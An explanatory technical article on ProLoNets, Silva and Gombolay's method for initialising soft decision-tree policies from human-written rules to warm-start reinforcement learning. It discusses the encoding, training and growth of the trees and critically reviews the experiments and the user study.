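# ProLoNets: Silva and Gombolay's method for starting reinforcement learning from human-written rules

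## The problem: learning from scratch when people already know something

Propositional Logic Nets, or ProLoNets, are tree-shaped neural networks whose initial weights come from if-then rules written by a person. The network starts by following the rules closely, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then improves on them. Andrew Silva and Matthew Gombolay of the Georgia Institute of Technology developed the method for tasks where people already know roughly what to do.

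Silva and Gombolay posted the work on the preprint server arXiv on 15 February 2019 and revised it three times. The last version, dated 23 September 2020, is titled *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The conference version, *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2021), appeared in May 2021 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference. Gombolay is an associate professor of interactive computing who works on human-robot interaction and explainable AI. According to Georgia Tech's profile *Matthew Gombolay*, he earned his doctorate in autonomous systems at MIT in 2017 and then worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, adapting his research for the US Navy. He and Silva also wrote a companion paper with three other researchers on the kind of tree that ProLoNets use.

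### Learning by reward

A small control problem called cart pole shows how reinforcement learning works. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a track, and the agent (the program that acts) has to keep the pole from falling. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* describes a version in which the agent receives four numbers at every step, together called the state: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The agent has two possible actions, pushing the cart left or right. It earns a reward of +1 for every step, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart runs too far along the track.

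A policy is the function the agent uses to choose an action in each state. "Push toward the side the pole leans to" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in the four numbers and outputs a probability for each push. Researchers usually write the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, rewards, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected reward over the long run.

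There are two common routes to such a policy. In Q-learning, the agent learns to estimate the future reward of each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. In policy gradient methods, it adjusts the policy directly. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, the companion paper, give the basic update, which in slightly altered notation is

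$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

Here θ denotes the policy's weights, η the size of the adjustment, and π the probability the policy gives action a in state s. A is the discounted reward the agent collected from that step onward. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely, so actions with a positive A become more likely in proportion to A.

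ProLoNets train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used variant introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO computes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Its objective does not reward moving this ratio outside a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to change the policy very much in a single update.

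Silva and colleagues supported their choice of policy gradient over Q-learning with a theoretical analysis of a very small problem. They used four states in a row, with reward in the middle two, and a tree with a single test whose threshold should settle at 2.5. Under Q-learning, the update vanished at five threshold values, only one of them correct, so training could stall at a wrong one. Under policy gradient, it vanished only at about 2.465. Starting from the other rewarded state gives 2.535, and the two values average 2.5.

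### Why a random start can fail

A new neural network normally starts with random weights, so its first policy acts almost randomly. This does little harm in cart pole, where every step earns a point. Some random episodes last longer and score higher than others, so even the first updates can use those differences to improve the policy.

Other tasks give a reward only after a long chain of correct choices. Suppose the agent must make ten correct decisions in a row, and only one of ten possible actions is correct each time. A uniformly random policy succeeds about once in ten billion attempts. In every other attempt, A is zero at every step, so the sum in the formula above is zero and the weights don't change. The agent learns nothing from these attempts, not even which ones came close to succeeding. Silva and Gombolay faced this difficulty with the full game of StarCraft II, a strategy game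 in which players build an economy and an army, and only a narrow range of action sequences leads to success.

A poor initial policy is a disadvantage even where rewards are less rare. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, showed that policy gradient can improve a policy steadily under suitable conditions, but their bound on the final result depends on the quality of the initial policy, which can be very bad if that policy is random.

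People often already know something that would help. Most can say within a few seconds which way to push the cart. Learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, ignores this knowledge. Silva and Gombolay objected to this, as did Hao, Wang and colleagues (2020) in *KoGuN*. They observed that a person who meets a new task uses common sense to form a first policy, and that even a partly wrong policy speeds up learning. Starting training from a policy that already contains some knowledge is called a warm start.

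### Rules and trees

The knowledge here takes the form of propositional rules. These are if-then statements, such as "if the pole leans right, push right", whose conditions are each either true or false. They have no variables that range over many objects, like the x in "for every enemy unit x".

A decision tree arranges such rules in order. Each decision node holds one yes-or-no test, such as whether the pole's angle is above zero, and the answer determines which of two branches the input follows. The path ends at a leaf, which in an ordinary tree names the action. A longer tree for cart pole might first test whether the cart is near the edge of the track and then test the pole's angle. Much of the appeal of a tree like this is that a person can trace the steps that lead to an action.

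Ordinary decision trees, called hard trees in this field, do not fit well with reinforcement learning. Gradient training needs the output to change slightly when a weight changes slightly, but moving a threshold slightly in a hard tree changes nothing for most inputs and completely changes the answer for a few. Silva and colleagues recount that earlier researchers worked around this by growing trees piece by piece, or by discarding the tree and learning it again from scratch as the policy changed. Neither approach performed nearly as well as neural networks.

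### What imitation asks of the expert

The more familiar way to pass on human knowledge is imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. In the simplest case, the expert supplies demonstrations, which are recordings of what the expert did in each state. But an imperfect copy soon drifts into states the expert never visited, where the recordings give no guidance. Online imitation learning addresses this by letting the learner act, then asking the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached.

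Online imitation requires an oracle, an expert who can label any state on request throughout training. Few people would be willing to do this. Cheng and colleagues remark that, for this reason, the expert is often an algorithm rather than a human demonstrator.

Silva and Gombolay wanted to ask a person for a set of rules once, before training. This takes less of the person's time and draws on a different ability. Someone whose reflexes are too slow to balance the pole with a keyboard may still know which way to push it. The hand-written rule set is called the heuristic, and how best to build it into a network is an open question. Silva and Gombolay compared their method with two existing ones that can use the same heuristic.

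### LOKI: imitate the rules, then let go

LOKI, short for "Locally Optimal search after K-step Imitation", is the algorithm that Cheng and colleagues, also at Georgia Tech, proposed. It runs in two phases:

- For the first K updates the learner acts with its own policy, queries the expert about the states it reaches, and shifts its action probabilities toward the expert's.
- After that the expert drops out, and the learner continues with ordinary policy gradient.

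LOKI draws K at random from a fixed range. The probability of drawing a value n is proportional to n raised to a chosen power (the third, in the experiments), so later switches are more likely than early ones. This randomness let Cheng and colleagues prove that the policy at the switch is, on average, at most a bounded amount worse than the expert, and that LOKI as a whole does almost as well as policy gradient started from the expert's own policy.

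Their simulations supported this. On a two-legged walking task, pure imitation took about 15 rounds to match an expert trained with 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, then stopped improving. LOKI improved as quickly and went on to outperform the expert.

In Silva and Gombolay's comparison, the expert is a program that follows the heuristic, so it can answer any number of queries. Because they tuned the switching point by hand instead of drawing it at random, the formal guarantee does not strictly apply, but the practical idea is the same.

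That proof compares LOKI with starting from the expert's policy, which Cheng and colleagues describe as the best one can hope for. LOKI spends its first phase getting near that policy through imitation. They could run the ideal case in their experiments because their expert was already a neural network, ready for more training. Written rules would first have to be turned into a trainable network. A direct way to do that would make the imitation phase unnecessary, and this is more or less what Silva and Gombolay set out to provide with ProLoNets.

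### DJINN: keep the shape of the tree

Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2017) introduced DJINN ("deep jointly-informed neural networks") in *Deep neural network initialization with decision trees* to spare scientists the guesswork of choosing a network's size and layout. Their algorithm learns a decision tree from data and then builds a network to match, with more layers for deeper trees. Each layer carries over the neurons of the previous layer and adds one for every branch at that level of the tree. Each new neuron connects only to the inputs and parent branches that the tree uses at that branch.

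DJINN does not give the network the content of the tree's tests. The weights on the new connections are random, as are the biases, which could have encoded the thresholds. Humbird and colleagues write that the mapping is "not intended to reproduce the decision tree", and they name encoding the thresholds as a possible improvement. For the cart pole rule, DJINN would connect the pole's angle to the two actions, but the initial weights would not encode that the dividing line is at zero or which side of it calls for a push to the right.

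This design is sensible for DJINN's original purpose of predicting quantities such as house prices or the energy yield of simulated fusion experiments, where there is plenty of data and the networks soon learn the thresholds. An agent that has to act from the first step is at a disadvantage because it must gather its own data with whatever policy it has. Silva and Gombolay gave DJINN the heuristic's tree, so comparing DJINN with a ProLoNet partly tests whether the content of rules matters or only their layout.

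### Older ways of putting rules into networks

The idea of writing rules into weights is much older than either of these methods. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) described KBANN, a system that translates propositional rules into a network whose answers at first match those of the rules exactly. KBANN then adds connections with a weight of zero so that the network can learn facts the rules left out. It changes all the weights very slightly and trains the network on labelled examples. On two DNA analysis problems, KBANN classified new cases better than methods that learned from examples alone, and it benefited even from rule sets that contained a good deal of wrong information. However, it was a classifier and needed someone to supply the correct answers.

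Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, applied the technique to reinforcement learning. A person watches a Q-learning agent and occasionally offers advice in a simple programming language. Lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000) give an example from a video game, where the advice is to move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The system inserts the advice into the network that estimates future reward, and further training refines it. Good advice raised the agent's reward no matter when in training it was given. However, the observer has to keep watching, and the advice becomes extra hidden units in an otherwise unreadable network.

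ProLoNets also build on soft decision trees, in which each test gives a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and each path counts in proportion to its probability. The output therefore changes smoothly with the weights, so gradients can train the whole tree at once. Silva and colleagues credit Suárez and Lutsko with one of the first such models, in 1999. Frosst and Hinton later used soft trees to make a neural network's knowledge easier to explain, in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017). They trained a tree on a network's predictions and reached 96.76% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 94.45% for a tree trained only on the true labels and 99.21% for a conventional network. A ProLoNet's tree instead gets its initial knowledge from a person, before any training.

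### What ProLoNets add, and where they apply

Silva and Gombolay's contribution is mainly a combination of existing ideas. A ProLoNet copies the heuristic's tests, actions and layout, as KBANN did for classification, and needs no labelled examples or teacher during training. The policy is a soft tree, so policy gradient can adjust all of it at once, and the tree can grow new decision nodes if the person's rules are too coarse. In *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) class ProLoNets among methods that transfer symbolic knowledge into a network's parameters.

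Silva and Gombolay state that the method has a limited scope. The actions must be discrete choices, such as left or right, because each leaf holds one weight for each possible action. The method therefore can't control a robot arm that needs an exact torque at each joint. The inputs must also be quantities whose meaning a person can name. The pole's angle qualifies, but a camera image of the same cart does not, because nobody can write a useful rule about the brightness of one pixel.

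## From written rules to a network that learns

For a small tree, a person can turn the rules into a ProLoNet by hand. Silva and Gombolay illustrate the steps with a single cart pole rule: if the cart is right of center, move left; otherwise, move right. The rule ignores the pole, but it has every part that a larger rule set needs.

### Turning rules into weights

Their Algorithm 1 goes through the person's tree one entry at a time. It turns each test on the state into a decision node with a weight vector *w* and a comparator *c*. The vector has one number for each input, all 0 except for a 1 at the input used in the rule. The comparator is the rule's threshold. The algorithm turns each action into a leaf, which is a vector with one number for each possible action, all 0 except for a 1 at the recommended action.

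In the example, the cart's position is the first of four inputs and the center of the track is at 0, so the decision node gets *w* = [1, 0, 0, 0] and *c* = 0. "Move left" becomes the leaf [1, 0] and "move right" becomes [0, 1]. The network also stores the path to each leaf. The test must be true to reach "move left" and false to reach "move right".

As printed, Algorithm 1 covers only tests of the form "this input is greater than that threshold". The code Silva released with the first version of the preprint handles "less than" by flipping signs. "Position below 1" gets a weight of −1 and a comparator of −1, because −x is greater than −1 exactly when x is less than 1. A node can also combine inputs. In lunar lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, one node gives a weight of 1 to each of two signals that show whether a leg is touching the ground. Its comparator is 1.2, so the test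 is true only if both legs are down.

Gombolay's CORE Robotics Lab later released *ProLoNets*, the official code for the AAAI paper, which added a DJINN agent and made dynamic growth optional. Silva's early code can't be exactly the program behind the published StarCraft results, because its two StarCraft networks take 194 and 32 inputs, while the paper gives 193 and 37.

### Computing an action

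Each decision node computes

$$D = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(w \cdot x - c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where x is the state and α is the confidence parameter. The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. D is close to 1 if the weighted input is far above the comparator, close to 0 if it is far below, and exactly 0.5 if the two are equal. It represents how likely the test is to be true, and 1 − D how likely it is to be false.

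Algorithm 3 turns these values into an action. For each leaf, it multiplies together D for every test that must be true on the way there and 1 − D for every test that must be false. The product is the leaf's share, p, and the shares of all the leaves add up to 1. It then multiplies each leaf's vector l by its share, adds up the results, and applies a softmax:

$$\pi(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_i p_i(x)\, l_i\Big)$$

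A softmax raises e to the power of each number in a list and divides each result by their sum, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities.

Silva and Gombolay use the state x = [2, 1, 0, 3] as an example. With α = 1, the node outputs σ(2) = 0.88. The weighted leaves sum to 0.88 × [1, 0] + 0.12 × [0, 1] = [0.88, 0.12], so the agent moves left with probability 0.88.

That answer leaves out the softmax, which their own description of the method includes and the early code applies. With the softmax, the probabilities are about [0.68, 0.32]. The softmax is easy to overlook because the leaves in a newly built tree already add up to valid probabilities. Training can make some leaf weights negative or greater than 1, and then something like a softmax is necessary.

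### How closely the first policy follows the rules

Silva and Gombolay write that ProLoNets can follow expert strategies immediately, but with the softmax this is an overstatement for many states. When the cart is at position 0.1, slightly right of center, the written rule always moves left. The node gives 0.525, and the final probabilities are about [0.51, 0.49], so the agent chooses almost at random. The paper's example state is much more favorable to the claim because the cart is at position 2, close to the edge of the track at 2.4, where the episode ends.

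Raising α makes the node sharper, but only up to a point:

| α | Node value at position 0.1 | Probability of moving left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The limit of 0.73 comes from the leaf. Even if every test is certain, the softmax receives a 1 for the recommended action and a 0 for each of the others. With n actions, the recommended one has probability e / (e + n − 1). That is 0.73 for cart pole's two actions, 0.48 for lunar lander's four, 0.23 for the StarCraft II minigame's ten, and 0.06 for the full game's 44.

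The early code uses these values by default, with leaves that contain exactly 0 and 1 and an α that starts at 1. Its cart pole tree is larger than the example, with 11 decision nodes and 12 leaves, but the result is similar. When the cart is standing still at the center and its pole leans 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the right, the written rules always push right, while the network built from them pushes right with a probability of about 0.52.

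In the StarCraft tasks, the early code partly offsets this by sampling from only the three most probable actions, which raises the probability of choosing a fully certain recommendation to 0.58. If a task requires ten correct decisions in a row, each among ten actions, a random policy would succeed once in ten billion attempts. A ProLoNet with correct and fully certain rules would succeed about once in 2.2 million attempts when sampling from all ten actions, and about once in 250 when sampling from the top three.

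So the rules initially bias the agent's choices without fully determining them. Some of this freedom is deliberate, since Silva and Gombolay want less confident nodes to lead to more exploration, even when the agent starts from an expert's rules. But the amount of freedom depends heavily on the number of actions, which has nothing to do with how much the expert knows. Larger leaf weights would be a simple way to control this freedom. With a weight of 5 instead of 1, an action that the rules recommend with certainty would have a probability of 0.94 among ten actions.

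### Training

Training can change every number in the tree: the weights, the comparators, the leaf vectors and α. Weights that start at 0 can change too, so a node that at first tests only the cart's position can gradually come to depend on the pole's angle as well, which makes the node somewhat harder for a person to read.

The value of α also affects how fast a node learns. The slope of a node's output with respect to its comparator has magnitude α × D × (1 − D). At position 0.1, this is about 0.25 with α = 1, but only about 0.0045 with α = 100, which is 55 times smaller. A very sharp node is almost a hard tree's test and resists gradient training in the same way, so starting with sharper rules makes them harder for training to correct.

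Silva and Gombolay update the network with PPO after each episode. PPO normally uses an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow. An action counts as good if it led to more reward than the critic estimated. In *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, they describe starting the critic as a copy of the actor. In the early code, the copy has the same tests and leaves but no softmax, and it gives one estimate for each action. At first, the critic tends to assign higher values to the actions the rules recommend. The rules contain no information about the size of future rewards, so these first estimates are only a rough ranking.

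The same version of the paper changes the PPO loss for StarCraft, but it describes the change in two incompatible ways. The change involves the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical. The text describes multiplying the update by this divergence, while Equation 1 divides by it. The choice matters:

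- Dividing makes updates smaller when the policy has already moved a long way, which fits PPO's aim of avoiding large changes. It needs a lower limit to avoid division by zero when the policies are identical.
- Multiplying makes updates larger when the policy has moved a long way, and gives no update at all when the policies are identical.

The early code multiplies by the factor in all tasks, not only in StarCraft, and computes it incorrectly. It passes plain probabilities to a function in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, that expects their logarithms. For two identical fifty-fifty policies, the function returns about −0.6 instead of the true divergence of zero. The code also computes a version of the factor limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, and uses whichever version gives the lower objective. For a worse-than-average action, this can select the negative factor, which reverses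 the update and makes the bad action more likely. Good actions still get a somewhat stronger push, so learning remains possible. The error also affects the rival networks, because they train with the same function. Silva may have corrected it before the published experiments.

For the full game of StarCraft II, Silva and Gombolay added another safeguard. They checked whether each update had raised the agent's chance of winning. If the chance had fallen, they undid the update and gathered new experience.

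### Growing the tree

A person who writes three rules gets a network with three decision nodes, which may be too few to represent a much better policy. Dynamic growth (Algorithm 2) adds nodes to the tree where needed.

The agent keeps two versions of its actor. The shallower one is the tree built from the rules. The deeper one replaces each of that tree's leaves with a decision node and two leaves, all with random weights. Only the shallower actor chooses actions, because the deeper one's random leaves lose much of the knowledge the person supplied. Both actors train on the resulting experience after each episode, so the deeper one can learn useful distinctions without affecting the agent's behavior.

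The agent then compares the leaves of the two trees by their entropy, a measure of how evenly a leaf spreads its weight over the actions:

$$H(l) = -\sum_a l_a \ln l_a$$

An even split between two actions has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, and a leaf that puts all its weight on one action has an entropy of 0. The agent replaces a leaf with the deeper actor's node and two leaves if

$$H(\text{old leaf}) > H(\text{new leaf 1}) + H(\text{new leaf 2}) + \varepsilon$$

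The constant ε, which is 0.1 in the preprint, keeps the tree from growing for a negligible gain. After a split, the deeper actor grows another random level at the same place for the next comparison.

In Silva and Gombolay's example, the old leaf is [0.5, 0.5], which gives no guidance, and the new leaves are [0.9, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.9]. The new node therefore separates states where one action is better from states where the other is. They write that the agent would grow here, but under their own rule it would not. The new leaves have an entropy of 0.325 each, or 0.650 together, which is less than the old leaf's 0.693, but adding ε brings the total to 0.750. Leaves of [0.95, 0.05] and [0.05, 0.95] would pass, with a total of 0.497 including ε.

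The splitting rule is strict because it adds the two new entropies together. Methods that grow ordinary decision trees usually take a weighted average, and by that measure the paper's example would be a clear improvement, from 0.693 to 0.325. With the sum, the new leaves must have, on average, less than half the entropy of the old one. A leaf that comes straight from a human-written rule has an entropy of 0, so it can't split until training makes it less certain.

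The early code is stricter still, because it applies a softmax to each leaf before computing the entropy, which makes every leaf look more even. The leaves in the paper's example then have a combined entropy of 1.24, and [1, 0] and [0, 1] still come to 1.16, far above the 0.693 of an even leaf. The code would split a leaf only if the new leaves were something like [2.5, 0] and [0, 2.5]. Training can produce such weights, but the deeper actor's leaves start as random numbers close to 0, so growth is likely to come late. Silva and Gombolay report that growth improved stability and average reward in their experiments.

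### What can go wrong

The most likely problem is vague nodes, often caused by the units of the inputs. Cart pole measures the pole's angle in radians, and the 12-degree limit is only 0.21 radians. With α = 1, a node that tests whether the angle is above zero can only give values between about 0.45 and 0.55. Counts can cause the same problem. In the full StarCraft game, one node tests whether the player has a gateway, a building that produces soldiers, by comparing the number of gateways with 0.5. It gives 0.38 for none and 0.62 for one, even though the count makes the answer certain. Node values that stay near 0.5 in every state are a sign of this problem. Rescaling the inputs or raising α before training would help.

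Vague nodes also pass weight to branches that the written rules would never reach. In the early code's lunar lander rules, one branch requires the craft's rate of rotation to be above 0.1 and then below −0.1, so an ordinary program would never follow it. In the soft tree, when the craft isn't rotating, the two tests together pass about 23% of the weight that arrives at the first one, so the action at the end of the branch affects what the agent does.

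A tree can have too few nodes or too many. With too few, one leaf has to serve states that need different actions, so its action weights drift toward an even split and the reward stops improving. Dynamic growth is meant to detect this. With too many, each leaf's share of the weight becomes small. If an input passes four tests in a row with a value of 0.88 each, only 60% of the weight reaches the intended leaf, and the rest goes to leaves meant for other situations. A sign of this is that no leaf has a large share, even in states where the rules are clear. Silva and Gombolay succeeded with as few as three nodes in cart pole and ten in lunar lander.

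The rules may also be wrong, or someone may copy them incorrectly. The early code contains the lunar lander rules twice, once as an ordinary program and once as network weights, and the two don't match. One test is whether the vertical speed is below 0.2 in the program but below −0.2 in the network, so a hovering craft passes the first version and fails the second. Mistakes like this are easy to make when every "less than" test requires flipping signs by hand. Comparing the program's choices with the network's most probable actions in a sample of states would reveal many of them before training begins. An error in the person's reasoning is harder to find this way, because the program and the network would match. It may show up as an initial reward below that of a randomly initialized network. Silva and Gombolay tested the effect of such errors by randomly flipping the signs of weights, comparators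 and leaves, and found that the method could tolerate some of them in the two simpler tasks.

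## Does the warm start help? The experiments and the user study

*Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments on five tasks. One of the authors wrote the rules for four of them, and Silva and Gombolay asked 15 volunteers to write the rules for the fifth, a wildfire simulation.

The first four tasks, from easiest to hardest, are cart pole, lunar lander, a StarCraft II minigame and the full game of StarCraft II. In the minigame, FindAndDefeatZerglings, a small squad searches a map for enemies called zerglings and kills them. A separate agent controls each member of the squad. In the full game, the agent plays whole matches against the game's built-in opponent.

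### The rival agents

Silva and Gombolay compared the ProLoNet with six alternatives:

- a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is an ordinary neural network
- a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which can also retain information from earlier steps
- LOKI, which imitates the heuristic before switching to reinforcement learning
- DJINN, which copies the layout of the heuristic's tree but not its thresholds
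- a random ProLoNet
- the heuristic itself, run as a fixed program

The MLP and LSTM were not strong baselines. In cart pole and lunar lander they had a single layer, no wider than the number of inputs. In StarCraft they had seven layers, which Silva and Gombolay chose after a search. The baseline agents were unstable even in the two simple tasks, and Silva and Gombolay suggest that their version of PPO may have lacked some of the small programming tricks that make it work well. Another possible cause is the miscalculated update in the early code, which the baseline networks shared.

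Cart pole is a beginner's exercise that ordinary networks normally learn easily. Their instability here suggests a problem with the training program or the network sizes. ProLoNets learned well with the same program, so they may be less sensitive to a poor setup, but these results can't show that they would beat a well-tuned network.

### Separating the rules from the growth

A full ProLoNet differs from an ordinary soft tree in that it starts from rules and can grow. Silva and Gombolay tested versions that lacked one of these features. The table gives average cumulative reward in thousands. The learning curves for these three tasks are averages over five runs.

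| Task | Full ProLoNet | Random ProLoNet | Shallow ProLoNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 449 ± 15 | 401 ± 26 | 415 ± 27 |
| Lunar lander | 86 ± 33 | 55 ± 19 | 49 ± 20 |
| Zerglings minigame | 8.9 ± 1.5 | −1.3 ± 0.6 | 8.8 ± 1.5 |

A standard cart pole episode earns at most 500 points, so a score of 449,000 must be a total over many episodes. These scores therefore depend on both how quickly an agent learned and how good it became.

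In cart pole, the rules made little difference. The shallow ProLoNet, which has the rules but can't grow, scored only slightly higher than the random one, and the gap is well within the variation between runs. This is expected in a task where random behavior already earns useful rewards.

In lunar lander, more surprisingly, the shallow ProLoNet did no better than the random one (49 against 55), so the rules alone gave no visible benefit. The score rose to 86 only when the tree could also grow, and even that gain is uncertain. If the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, the difference between 49 and 86 is about twice its standard error. If they are standard errors, the difference is about the same size as its standard error, which is weak evidence.

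It is also odd that growth helped so much, because the splitting rule in the early code is so strict that few leaves should pass it. Either the published program used a less strict rule, or a few late splits improved performance a great deal.

The minigame gave the opposite result. The rules raised the score from −1.3 to 8.8, and growth added only 0.1. The best-performing tree had just six decision nodes and seven leaves. The ProLoNet improved on the heuristic, whereas LOKI, which imitated the same heuristic before switching to reinforcement learning, only matched it. However, the phrase "best-performing initialization" suggests that Silva and Gombolay tried several rule sets, which would give the warm start more chances to succeed.

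### Deliberate mistakes in the rules

The sign-flipping test shows roughly how good the rules need to be. Before training, Silva and Gombolay flipped signs in the rules at rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, capping the flips at twice that rate within each of the weights, comparators and leaves. A flipped weight can turn "the pole leans right" into "the pole leans left", and a flipped leaf discourages the action it used to recommend.

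| Task | Undamaged | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 449 | 426 | 369 | 424 |
| Lunar lander | 86 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Zerglings minigame | 8.9 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.1 |

The cart pole scores support Silva and Gombolay's conclusion that, in simple tasks, the method tolerates mistakes. But the scores don't fall steadily as the damage increases, which suggests that much of the variation is due to chance.

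In lunar lander, the damaged agents scored about half as much as the full ProLoNet and about the same as the shallow one with correct rules. The right comparison depends on whether the damaged agents could grow. If they could not, the mistakes had almost no effect, but there was little advantage to lose, since correct rules had not beaten random weights in shallow agents. If they could, the mistakes removed the whole advantage of correct rules.

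The minigame is the most informative case because the rules clearly mattered there. Damaging the rules lowered the agent's score by a third to just over half, but every agent with damaged rules still scored far higher than the random ProLoNet, which started with no rules.

These tests cover only reversed rules, but people are probably more likely to leave out a situation or set a threshold slightly wrong. Silva and Gombolay acknowledge that someone could deliberately write rules that make an agent start out worse than random, and they expect training to overcome this only in simple tasks.

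### The full game of StarCraft II

The most striking result came from the full game. After 5,000 episodes, no competing method had won a match against the easiest built-in opponent. The ProLoNet won some matches from the start, then moved on to harder opponents as it improved.

| Opponent | ProLoNet's win rate at the start | ProLoNet's win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% |
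| Easy | 10.9% | 100% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% |

Silva and Gombolay write that the agent reached 100% against the opponents below "hard", but their table gives 82.2% for medium. The improvement is large by either figure.

The starting win rate explains much of the warm start's advantage, because an agent that already wins one in every seven to ten matches has successes to learn from.

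The safeguard that undoes harmful updates adds to this advantage, because it can separate good updates from bad ones when an agent already wins 14% of its matches. If an agent never wins, its chance of winning can't fall, so the safeguard never rejects an update. Some of the rise from 14% to 100% may come from this repeated selection, but there is no version of the ProLoNet without the safeguard to compare.

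The largest gap in the evidence is the heuristic's own win rate. Silva and Gombolay's table gives "all others" a win rate of 0% at every level. According to the caption, this group includes every agent on the comparison list, and the heuristic is on that list. Taken literally, this means the hand-written program won no matches, while a network built from it won more than 10% of its matches before any training. This is possible, because the network chooses its actions partly at random and might by chance do something the fixed program never does. But Silva and Gombolay name only learning agents when they discuss the failures, so they may not have meant to count the heuristic.

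The meaning of the result depends on how often the program itself wins. If it wins half its matches against the easiest opponent, the ProLoNet's 14% would reflect how much the soft tree dilutes the rules, and part of the later improvement would only recover what the person already knew. LOKI's score would then suggest that it failed to copy the rules, perhaps because of the network's size or the hand-tuned switching point, since a network that successfully imitated a winning program should win sometimes. If the program never wins, LOKI had nothing useful to imitate, and the ProLoNet's early wins are partly due to its randomness.

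### Rules from people without training

An author who knows both the game and the method is unusually well placed to write good rules. The user study tested whether other people could write good rules too.

Silva and Gombolay built a simulation in which two drones track two wildfires on a 500 by 500 grid. Each drone receives six numbers, which give its distances from the fires and whether it is the closer drone to each. It can move north, south, east or west. The reward is the negative of the distance between drones and fires, so a perfect score would be zero. The drones can't communicate, but they use the same network weights.

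The 15 participants were aged 21 to 29 and were mostly computer science students. Each session took about 45 minutes. Participants watched a visualization of the task, described a strategy aloud and then built it on screen by choosing from ready-made state checks and actions. The checks included "If Fire 1 is to my west" and "If I am the closest drone to Fire 2". The software arranged their choices into a decision tree, which became a ProLoNet and trained in the simulation.

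The strongest rival was the random ProLoNet. The medians were as follows, with the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) in brackets:

| | Participants' ProLoNets | Random ProLoNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −23 (19) | −87 (26) |
| After training | −7.9 (29) | −52 (7.9) |

The "before training" figure may include some learning, because Silva and Gombolay describe measuring the first 50 and the last 50 episodes, and the agents update after every episode.

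The typical participant's rules performed better before training than the random ProLoNet did after all its training. Silva and Gombolay used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs up results, ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks on each side. The participants' advantage was significant both before training (W = 1, p < 0.001) and after it (W = 15, p = 0.011). A W of 1 means that only the smallest of the 15 differences favored the random ProLoNet. Reinforcement learning also significantly improved the participants' agents (W = 4, p < 0.01).

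The test is a slightly awkward choice for comparing participants' agents with the random ProLoNet, because it requires paired data and nothing naturally links one person's agent to one random run. An unpaired test would suit the data better, though the gap before training is so large that it would probably give the same answer.

Training made the typical agent much better, but some sets of rules still led to poor results. The interquartile range after training was 29, and no score can be above zero, so about a quarter of the trained agents scored −29 or worse. That is worse than the median score before training, which was −23.

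The medians correspond to reductions in distance of about 74% before training and 85% after it. In the abstract, Silva and Gombolay instead claim that expected reward increased by over 80% before training and over 60% after it, but they do not show how they derived those figures. The medians would satisfy both claims if the before and after reductions were swapped, but that may be a coincidence.

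### How much did the menu know?

Before the participants began, the researchers had already decided which facts about the world were worth testing and had translated each one into weights and a threshold. The check "If Fire 1 is to my west" gave participants the idea that direction matters and set the dividing line at the drone's own position. The "closest drone" checks gave them more help, because they nearly solve the problem of dividing two fires between two drones that can't talk to each other. A participant who combined the checks in the obvious way (if Fire 1 is mine and it is to the west, go west) would have a good policy.

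The random ProLoNet received the same six inputs but had to learn useful tests during training. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the participants' choices and the menu they chose from. A fairer test of what the participants knew would include trees assembled at random from the same menu. If those trees also beat random weights by a wide margin, much of the credit would belong to the people who wrote the menu's checks.

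Silva and Gombolay found no effect of experience with robots, strategy games or teaching by demonstration on how useful a person's rules were. But with 15 people, most from one field, the study could have detected only a very large effect. It supports the claim that computer science students can write useful rules with a well-designed menu, but leaves open whether a firefighter could.

Surprisingly, the strongest rival was a random ProLoNet, which had no rules. It did better than LOKI and DJINN, even though both received the best participant's rules. The soft tree seems to have suited the task even without human knowledge, or else the other networks were again poorly tuned.

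### From a menu to plain English

Building a tree on screen is still an unfamiliar way to explain a strategy. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees*, Tambwekar, Silva, Gombolay and colleagues (2021) tried to let people describe a policy in ordinary sentences. They published the work in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in June 2023.

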